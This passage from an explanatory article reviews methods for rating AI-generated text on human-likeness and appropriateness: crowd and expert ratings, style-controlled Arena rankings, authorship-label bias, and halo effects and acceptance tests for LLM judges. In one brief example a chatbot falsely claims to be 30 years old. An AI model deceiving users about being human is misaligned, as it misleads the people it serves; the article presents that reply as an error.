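| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

The ratings imply that crowd workers would prefer a correct long answer to a long one with major errors only 59% of the time, and would prefer the long one with major errors to a correct short one 58% of the time. They imply that experts would prefer the correct answer in both cases, 83% of the time in the first and 69% in the second.

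Wu and Aji summarise their results as a preference for factual errors over short answers and grammatical mistakes. The crowd workers did prefer factual errors to short answers, but their ratings for factual errors and bad grammar differ by only 10 points, which is close to an even split. The experts clearly preferred bad grammar to major factual errors.

Wu and Aji suggest separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language, but these did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgements. Raters can only use a separate accuracy scale to report false claims that they have noticed.

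### Asking raters to ignore the content

Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, asked German speakers to rate the language of machine translations and summaries while disregarding the content as far as possible. The method comes from quality-of-experience testing, which telecommunications engineers use to measure how much a service pleases or annoys its users. Participants rated the texts on about 20 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "simple" and "complicated", using sliders from 0 to 6. The instructions included a warning that there might be errors, but no mention that machines had written the texts.

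Pham and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups adjectives that raters use in similar ways. They found four dimensions for each kind of text:

| Translations | Summaries |
|---|---|
| Precision | Linguistic logic |
| Complexity | Complexity |
| Grammaticality | Clarity |
| Transparency | Predictability |

Precision and linguistic logic each explained more than half of the variance in their ratings. Both include the pair "complete" and "incomplete", so the raters paid at least some attention to the content of the texts. A general impression of each text could also produce one factor this large.

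The instruction seems to have had some effect. One summary says that the poet Viktor von Strauss und Torney became famous as the first ambassador of the People's Republic of China, although he died 50 years before that state existed. That summary scored 3.5 for linguistic logic, well above the 2.3 for a summary with garbled sentences.

None of these dimensions is human-likeness, so the method is more useful for finding out which qualities readers notice, before deciding what to ask them. Pham and colleagues cut their list to four adjective pairs per kind of text, and a new group's ratings correlated with the original ones at about 0.8.

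### Style-controlled rankings

Public rankings of chat models have to deal with style after the votes are in. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people write a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. A model can gain votes by writing longer replies with more headings and bold text. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site adjusts for this. They add style to the Bradley–Terry model that turns the votes into ratings:

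$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}, \qquad t = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f$$

The terms $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. For each feature $f$, such as length or the number of headings, $z_f$ is how much more of it A's reply has than B's, and $\gamma_f$ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The regression can estimate both the strengths and the effects because the same model writes replies of different lengths. If a model's longer replies win more often than its shorter ones against similar opponents, $\gamma$ for length is positive.

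Li and colleagues divide the difference in length between two replies by their combined length. This gives 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words), but 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40 tokens. They then standardise each feature so that the coefficients can be compared.

The site's 2024 coefficient for length was 0.249, which means that if two models are equally strong and one reply is longer by one standardised unit, the longer reply should win 56% of the time. Length mattered more than any kind of formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the adjusted ranking has been the site's default since May 2025. The paper's own votes gave a length coefficient of 0.17 at one stage and 0.39 at the next. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes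 an extension that also adjusts for emoji and emotional tone.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied the method to about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, the French government's version of such a site. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 27% per standard deviation when it was the only style feature in the model. The increase fell to 19% when other formatting was included, and to 11% when length and language were added too. An 11% increase in the odds turns an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning. Varied vocabulary, which readers can't see at a glance, had a larger effect of 16.8%.

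The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places. But Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability better. They recommend publishing both rankings.

The adjustment can go wrong because style is sometimes part of quality. Explaining its reasoning makes a model's reply longer and possibly more useful, and the regression may attribute some of that usefulness to length. The regression also assumes that each extra unit of length has the same effect on $t$. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem.

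A style-controlled ranking is based on which replies voters preferred, and its regression removes only the influence of the features that someone thought to count. The ranking therefore doesn't measure appropriateness. Nor does it isolate human-likeness, because bold text and headings don't make a chat message look more like one from a person. A more direct test of their effect would randomly assign people to see the same reply with or without formatting.

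### Who readers think wrote it

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) varied the author labels on texts without changing the texts. The French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one short story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. In 2025, they asked 556 people to compare pairs of versions and choose the one that better matched the named style. Some people saw no author labels, some saw correct labels and some saw reversed labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

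| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | AI models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People and AI models judged how well a text fitted a requested style, which is a question of appropriateness. Believing that a person had written the text made people more likely to say that it fitted. Reversing the authorship labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI models' choices by 34.3.

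Fame may explain part of the effect on people, because the labels included the names of Queneau and his translator. The AI models showed a similar bias with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but Haverals and Martin didn't test people with those labels.

An author label may not sway people when they can check the answer. One exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt uses it nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose that attempt, compared with 6 of 33 when the label credited it to Queneau, though these numbers are small. The AI models chose it more often when the labels were reversed, in 23 of 36 runs compared with 11 of 38 with correct labels.

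The AI models also had to explain their choices, and their standards changed with the labels. For the exercise in Cockney, a London dialect, the translation imitates the accent with heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4 mostly adds slang. With correct labels, the models praised this spelling as committed and chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time. With the labels reversed, one model called the same spelling "caricatured", and the models chose GPT-4's version 90% of the time. People's choices shifted by only 12 points.

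Evaluators should hide where a text came from, as *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends. This includes deleting openings like "Here is the rewritten version", as Haverals and Martin did. If labels have to appear, evaluators can reverse them for half the raters, provided they explain the deception afterwards. In Haverals and Martin's study, the results for correct and reversed labels average 54.7%, close to the 55.3% without labels.

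Removing authorship labels doesn't stop raters from guessing who wrote each text. An evaluator can ask for their guesses at the end, which at least shows how well authorship was hidden.

### When sounding human is inappropriate

*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) gives an example from real chat data in which someone asks a chatbot how old it is. The reply "i am 30 years old" sounds more human than "I am an AI and do not have a physical form", but it is false, and the user preferred the less human-like reply. Hosking and colleagues included acting like a person in their list of errors.

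Cheng and colleagues measure human-like tone by how much more probable a text $x$ is after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said":

$$\text{HumT}(x) = \log \frac{P(\text{he said } x) + P(\text{she said } x)}{P(\text{it said } x)}$$

The score is calculated from probabilities given by GPT-2, an early language model. "Hello!" gets a positive score and computer code gets a negative one. The score reflects how personal the tone is, not whether a person wrote the text, so an encyclopedia article by a human author could score low.

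In all five collections of human preferences that Cheng and colleagues analysed, the preferred replies had a less human-like tone on average. The differences were small; the largest, about 4%, was in a collection with many questions about values and politics.

Tone may not be the reason for the preference. In another of their examples, someone asks how to make a piece of code asynchronous. One reply begins by promising to help, and the other starts explaining how. The more personal reply lost, but that might be because it took longer to answer the question.

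Cheng and colleagues also trained a model to sound less human and had people compare its replies with the original model's on 500 prompts. People preferred the new model 40% of the time and the original 36%, which isn't a significant difference. Some found the new replies less wordy, and one disliked an AI "implying that it's sorry". Others liked the original because it was friendly and engaging.

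A human tone probably suits some tasks. For greetings, the preferred replies were about 3% more human-like, though the difference wasn't significant. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which people favoured more empathetic language for emotional support. If a user has asked the chatbot to play a 30-year-old sailor, "i am 30 years old" is the right answer. This agrees with the speech study in which human-sounding voices were more convincing as actors and less convincing as AI assistants.

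An appropriateness question for chat should state the chatbot's role, for example "How well does this reply suit a companion app?" A high human-likeness score shouldn't count as an achievement until someone has shown that the users want a human tone.

### A worked rating sheet

The example question is "Why is Canada warmer in July than in January?" Each of the four replies is two sentences and 30 words long, with no formatting or hedging.

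| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | It's because the Earth is tilted. In July Canada's half of the planet leans towards the sun, so the sunlight hits the ground more directly and the days last longer. | It's because the Earth's orbit is oval. In July the planet swings closer to the sun, so the sunlight is stronger when it gets here and the ground warms up. |
| Stilted | The reason is the Earth's tilt. During July, inclination of Canada's hemisphere is towards the sun, whereby sunlight has more direct incidence on the ground and days have greater length. | The reason is the Earth's oval orbit. During July, position of the planet is nearer the sun, whereby sunlight has greater strength here and warming of the ground takes place. |

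(The Earth is actually farthest from the sun in early July.)

Different people rate the two qualities, and each person sees only one of the four replies to any question. The human-likeness group sees the reply by itself:

> **How much does this read like something a person wrote?** Answer from "Not at all" to "Completely". Judge the wording. People often get facts wrong, so a factual mistake doesn't make a text less human.

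The appropriateness group also sees the question:

> **Does the reply address the question?** Answer "Yes", "Partly" or "No". **Is each sentence correct?** Choose "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" or "Can't tell". Please look up anything you aren't sure of. A sentence is accurate only if everything in it is. Awkward wording doesn't make a sentence inaccurate.

The correctness labels follow a fact-checking task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Correctness needs its own rating question because all four replies, including the wrong ones, are on topic. On a single scale for how well a reply responds, some raters would give the wrong replies full marks for staying on topic and others would give them no marks.

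One question can't show much, so an evaluator would write similar sets of replies for perhaps 40 questions. Suppose raters call this proportion of the replies accurate:

| | Correct replies | Wrong replies | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 92% | 40% | 1.66 |
| Stilted | 85% | 25% | 1.71 |

In these invented results, raters distinguish correct replies from wrong ones about equally well in both styles. Natural wording makes them more likely to believe a reply, whether or not it is true. If the evaluator had included only wrong replies, they would have seen only the 40% and the 25%, and might have concluded that natural wording makes errors harder to detect.

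## Using AI models as the raters

Many evaluators now use a language model, called a judge, to score outputs in place of people. One clear advantage in a two-axis evaluation is that a judge can rate a reply's human-likeness and appropriateness in separate calls, so the first score doesn't influence the second. But the same general impression of the reply can still affect both scores.

### Eighteen kinds of edit

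Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found strong signs that early AI judges confused one quality with another. They first noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities of a summary correlated much more closely with one another than experts' scores did. Random error in the experts' scores could explain part of that difference, so the researchers looked for better evidence by editing texts.

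They drew on about 300 papers to define 11 qualities and arranged them in a tree. Readability, for example, includes fluency, which includes grammaticality, while adequacy includes faithfulness to the source. They designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage only one quality and any broader qualities that include it. In one summary, Josh wants to buy a tablet and Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple. A spelling edit changes "wants" to "wantts", and a factual edit makes Brian recommend Apple.

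GPT-4 produced the edited versions of 1,000 texts. Forty annotators judged which qualities each edit in a sample should affect. When they had detailed definitions, their answers matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

GPT-3.5 scored every version from 1 to 5, rating one quality per prompt. The table shows the average drop in fluency and adequacy, the two scores closest to human-likeness and appropriateness. The last column is the drop in the score that should have stayed the same, divided by the drop in the other score.

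| Edit | Drop in fluency | Drop in adequacy | Off-target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 0.76 | 23% |
| Wrong verb forms | 2.43 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Contradicted facts | 2.80 | 3.18 | 88% |
| Swapped names and things | 1.97 | 2.31 | 85% |
| Unsupported additions | 0.27 | 0.63 | 43% |

Misspelling words lowered adequacy ratings about a quarter as much as fluency ratings, although the summaries still gave the same information. The effect in the other direction was much larger. Edits that contradicted the source lowered fluency ratings almost as much as adequacy ratings, even though the new sentences read well. People rating gestures would probably show the opposite pattern, but a language model with the source in its prompt may detect a contradiction as easily as a spelling mistake.

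GPT-4 detected the intended damage from each edit better than GPT-3.5 did, but it also made larger cuts to scores that the edit should not have affected. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for evaluation, did worst on both counts. Longer definitions hardly changed GPT-3.5's behaviour, and its scores still moved together when the prompt gave no criterion at all. This suggests that GPT-3.5 applies a default standard of quality regardless of what it is asked to rate.

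The annotators said what each edit should change, but they didn't score the texts as GPT-3.5 did. The experiment therefore shows that the AI judges mixed up the qualities, but not whether people would have mixed them up less.

### Later tests of judges

Later studies have used different tests, so they can't show how far judges have improved on this one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 1,000 medical conversations with answers by the models Gemma and LLaMA. It kept the answers the same but reversed the meaning of each criterion, so that an answer that met the original should fail the new one. The verdict changed as it should in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma's answers and 32.2% with LLaMA's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that could hardly account for so many unchanged verdicts.

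Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, used seven judges to assess whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. They set each judge's cut-off so that harmless edits, such as a change of register, rarely affected its verdict. At those cut-offs, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators said should change them. A judge that is rarely swayed by irrelevant changes can therefore also miss most of the relevant ones.

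Some evidence suggests that judges process the two kinds of fault differently. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) traced how errors in summaries affect the inner layers of two small judges. The part of the network that relates words to one another responded across the neighbouring words when a preposition was wrong, but only at the changed word when a name or number was swapped. Each judge gave a single overall rating, so the experiment doesn't show whether these differences would appear in two separate scores.

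### Twelve judges marking essays

The fullest comparison of AI judges with people is Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit, for which he or she fixed the hypotheses and main analyses in advance. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored 977 Brazilian students' essays three times. Each time, the model gave one score for each of the five competencies in ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam.

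Residual halo is the correlation left between a rater's scores after allowing for essay quality and rater severity. The models' residual halo averaged 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Sunkavalli calculated the same statistic for the trained people who had marked two sets of English essays.

The planned test required the models' average to exceed the pooled human figure of 0.148 by more than 0.10, and it cleared that margin by 0.016. But the models and the people had marked different essays, in different languages and on different scales. Sunkavalli then had the models score the English essays on the same traits as the human markers, and analysed the models and human markers together.

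| Essays | People, analysed alone | People, analysed with the models | Models, analysed with the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 |
| Set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 |

In the joint analysis, the people show more halo than most of the models, although they had not marked anything again.

In an invented example, two human markers enjoy an essay's humour and each give it an extra point for both content and style. If the analysis includes only these two markers, the extra points count as essay quality and leave no residual. If it also includes 11 models that give no extra points for the humour, the essay's average on each score rises by only 2/13 of a point, or 0.15. Each human then has a residual of +0.85 on both scores, which looks like halo. But because the models are the majority, the analysis counts much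 of what they have in common as essay quality, including any halo they share.

The audit therefore gives no simple ranking of models and human markers. The models look worse than the markers of set 7 and about as good as those of set 8 when the two groups are analysed separately, but better than most of the markers when they are analysed together. The statistical model also gives each essay a single quality for all its traits, which can hide halo. Sunkavalli ran the joint analysis only after seeing the first result, and regards the question as open. The human scores for the Brazilian essays don't settle it either. Their residual halo was 0.48, close to the highest figure for a model, but the scores came from unidentified markers on essay-correction websites, and the models again dominated the analysis.

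Even a clear answer for essays would apply only partly to human-likeness and appropriateness. Essay traits are mostly skills, and a student who organises an argument well often writes good sentences too. ENEM includes command of written Portuguese and development of the set topic, which resemble fluency and fit, but the 0.264 figure averages all ten pairs of competencies, not just that pair. Nobody rated how human the essays seemed, and since students wrote them all, there would have been little difference to detect. Essays also contain few cases comparable to a lifelike gesture that belongs to another sentence, which should score high on human-likeness and low on appropriateness.

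### Which remedies have measured effects

Scoring each criterion in its own call has the clearest effect on halo. When Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper models on 125 essays, their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. But Hu and colleagues also used one quality per prompt and still found the problem, so separate calls don't remove it.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports how much a score changes when the model judges other criteria in the same call. Qwen3-32B scored answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4. When it judged two criteria together, its scores differed by an average of 0.20 points from those it gave when judging each criterion alone. With eight criteria, the average difference was 0.36 points. An evaluation with only two criteria should therefore be affected less than one with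 a long checklist.

Using a separate call for each criterion doesn't clearly make the scores more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared separate calls with a single call for all criteria, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of outputs with human labels. Only four of the 27 comparisons showed a significant difference, two in each direction. The two that survived the main correction for multiple testing both favoured the single call, by about 6 percentage points, on essays by English learners. Luna and Gemini had been scoring those essays well below the human markers, and their scores rose in the single call, so the gain may come more from less severe scoring than from better separation of stronger and weaker essays. The markers' scores may also contain halo, which would make a judge with the same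 fault look more accurate.

Using separate calls took about five times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. For a two-axis evaluation, that is a modest extra cost for reducing the halo effect.

Hiding the input when a judge rates naturalness should help for the same reason as with people, but there seems to be no published measurement of its effect on halo. The judge still needs to be asked how human-like the text is, because the probability a language model assigns to a text is a poor substitute for the judge's answer. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) studied a score of this kind, which is lower when another model can predict the text more easily. The output of a program that repeats a dataset's 64 most common tokens in a fixed order scored 29.4, while real text from the dataset scored 56.9.

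The effect of pairwise prompts on halo is also unmeasured, and these prompts can make a judge look better than it is. When Chen and colleagues gave a simple predictor both responses in a pair, it reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets from surface features alone. Attaching author labels to responses also changed AI models' pairwise choices more than people's. Mismatched pairs should help here.

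Cases where the criteria conflict are the most useful for testing other pairwise judges. If people prefer one response for its logic and the other for its accuracy, a judge with a single general preference must get one of those comparisons wrong. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides human judgements of such cases for models that judge images and text.

Training on separately collected human scores could teach a model that two scores may differ, but the available evidence doesn't isolate that effect. Perplexity trained a judge called the Decider partly on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human scores for separate attributes of chat replies. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the Decider matched that dataset's labels 63% of the time, compared with 39% to 55% for the three general models, but a baseline that ignored the replies matched 60%. The dataset's scores for correctness and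 helpfulness also correlate at 0.94, so a model trained on them mostly learns to give both the same score. The training data would have to come from raters who judged human-likeness and appropriateness separately, and include plenty of outputs that are good on only one.

Training a model on its own single-criterion verdicts has larger measured effects, though on consistency rather than accuracy. On scientific questions, the share of answers for which Qwen3-8B gave every criterion the same score whether it rated the criteria together or separately rose from 22% to 59% after training. This training does not remove any halo effect already present in the separate verdicts. On medical conversations, the agreement between the model's joint verdicts and GPT-4.1's fell slightly after training, from 77% to 73%.

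Hu and colleagues found that telling the judge to consider only the named criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. Having it list the faults first, or check its own rating afterwards, had no reliable effect. Even when a judge's explanation focuses on the right criterion, its score may not depend on that criterion. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, had three judges list errors before giving a score, then altered the lists and had the judges score again. One alteration added an error described as ruining the entire text, yet the score stayed the same for at least 56% of stories and at least 29% of summaries.

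A panel of judges won't cancel out a fault they share. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the three general models repeated 96% of the most confident mistakes made by another judge, Jev. If their mistakes had been independent, the models would have repeated about half.

### An acceptance test

Because results vary so much between judges, an evaluator should test the one they plan to use on their own kind of output. The test edits one axis only and records the change in both scores:

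$$\text{off-target share} = \frac{\text{change in the score for the untouched axis}}{\text{change in the score for the edited axis}}$$

For chat, the evaluator might take 200 good replies and write two new versions of each. One has the same content in stilted wording, and the other answers a slightly different question in equally natural wording. It helps to write down each edit's expected effect beforehand, as *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, requires. People should also check a sample of the edits, because one that accidentally changes both human-likeness and appropriateness would make an accurate judge seem inaccurate.

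The judge then scores the original and edited replies in separate calls. These results are invented and use a scale from 1 to 5:

| Judge | Edit | Human-likeness | Appropriateness | Off-target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, both scores in one call | Stilted wording | −1.20 | −0.30 | 25% |
| A, both scores in one call | Different question | −0.80 | −1.60 | 50% |
| A, separate calls, question hidden for human-likeness | Stilted wording | −1.20 | −0.24 | 20% |
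| A, separate calls, question hidden for human-likeness | Different question | −0.08 | −1.60 | 5% |
| B, separate calls, question hidden for human-likeness | Stilted wording | −0.10 | −0.01 | 10% |
| B, separate calls, question hidden for human-likeness | Different question | −0.01 | −0.05 | 20% |

Hiding the question from judge A while it rates human-likeness almost stops it from marking down replies that answer the wrong question. Stilted wording still lowers the appropriateness scores it gives, because it has to read the wording to judge whether the reply fits the question.

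Judge B has a lower share than A for stilted wording, but only because its scores barely change at all. In a real example from *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025), edits that weakened the contribution of research papers lowered an AI reviewer's contribution score by 0.03 on a four-point scale and its soundness score by 0.02. The share would be 67%, but both changes are too small to mean much. An evaluator should report the changes themselves, and calculate a share only when the score on the edited axis changes by a set minimum, such as half a point.

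The share also needs a margin of error. Suppose the change in judge A's appropriateness score after the stilted edit, with both scores in one call, has a standard deviation of 0.7 across the 200 replies. The average change of −0.30 then has a 95% interval of about −0.40 to −0.20, which puts the share between 17% and 33%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the human-likeness score. The average change can also be zero when individual scores do change, for example if the edit raises appropriateness by half a point for 100 replies and lowers it by half a point for the other 100. Scoring the unedited replies twice shows how much the scores vary by chance. Larger changes than that after an edit are a warning, even if they cancel out. If one score varies much more between replies than the other, dividing each score's change by its own standard deviation makes the share easier to interpret.

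Each new version of a judge model needs its own test. In Sunkavalli's audit, residual halo rose from 0.25 for Nova Lite to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite, but fell from 0.38 for Llama 3.3 to 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick.

People can take the same test, with each person seeing only one version of a reply. The test compares people with an AI judge more fairly than residual halo does, because a rater's result doesn't depend on who else is in the analysis. If stilted wording gave people an off-target share of 35% and the judge 20%, the judge would be better at ignoring style when rating those replies for appropriateness.
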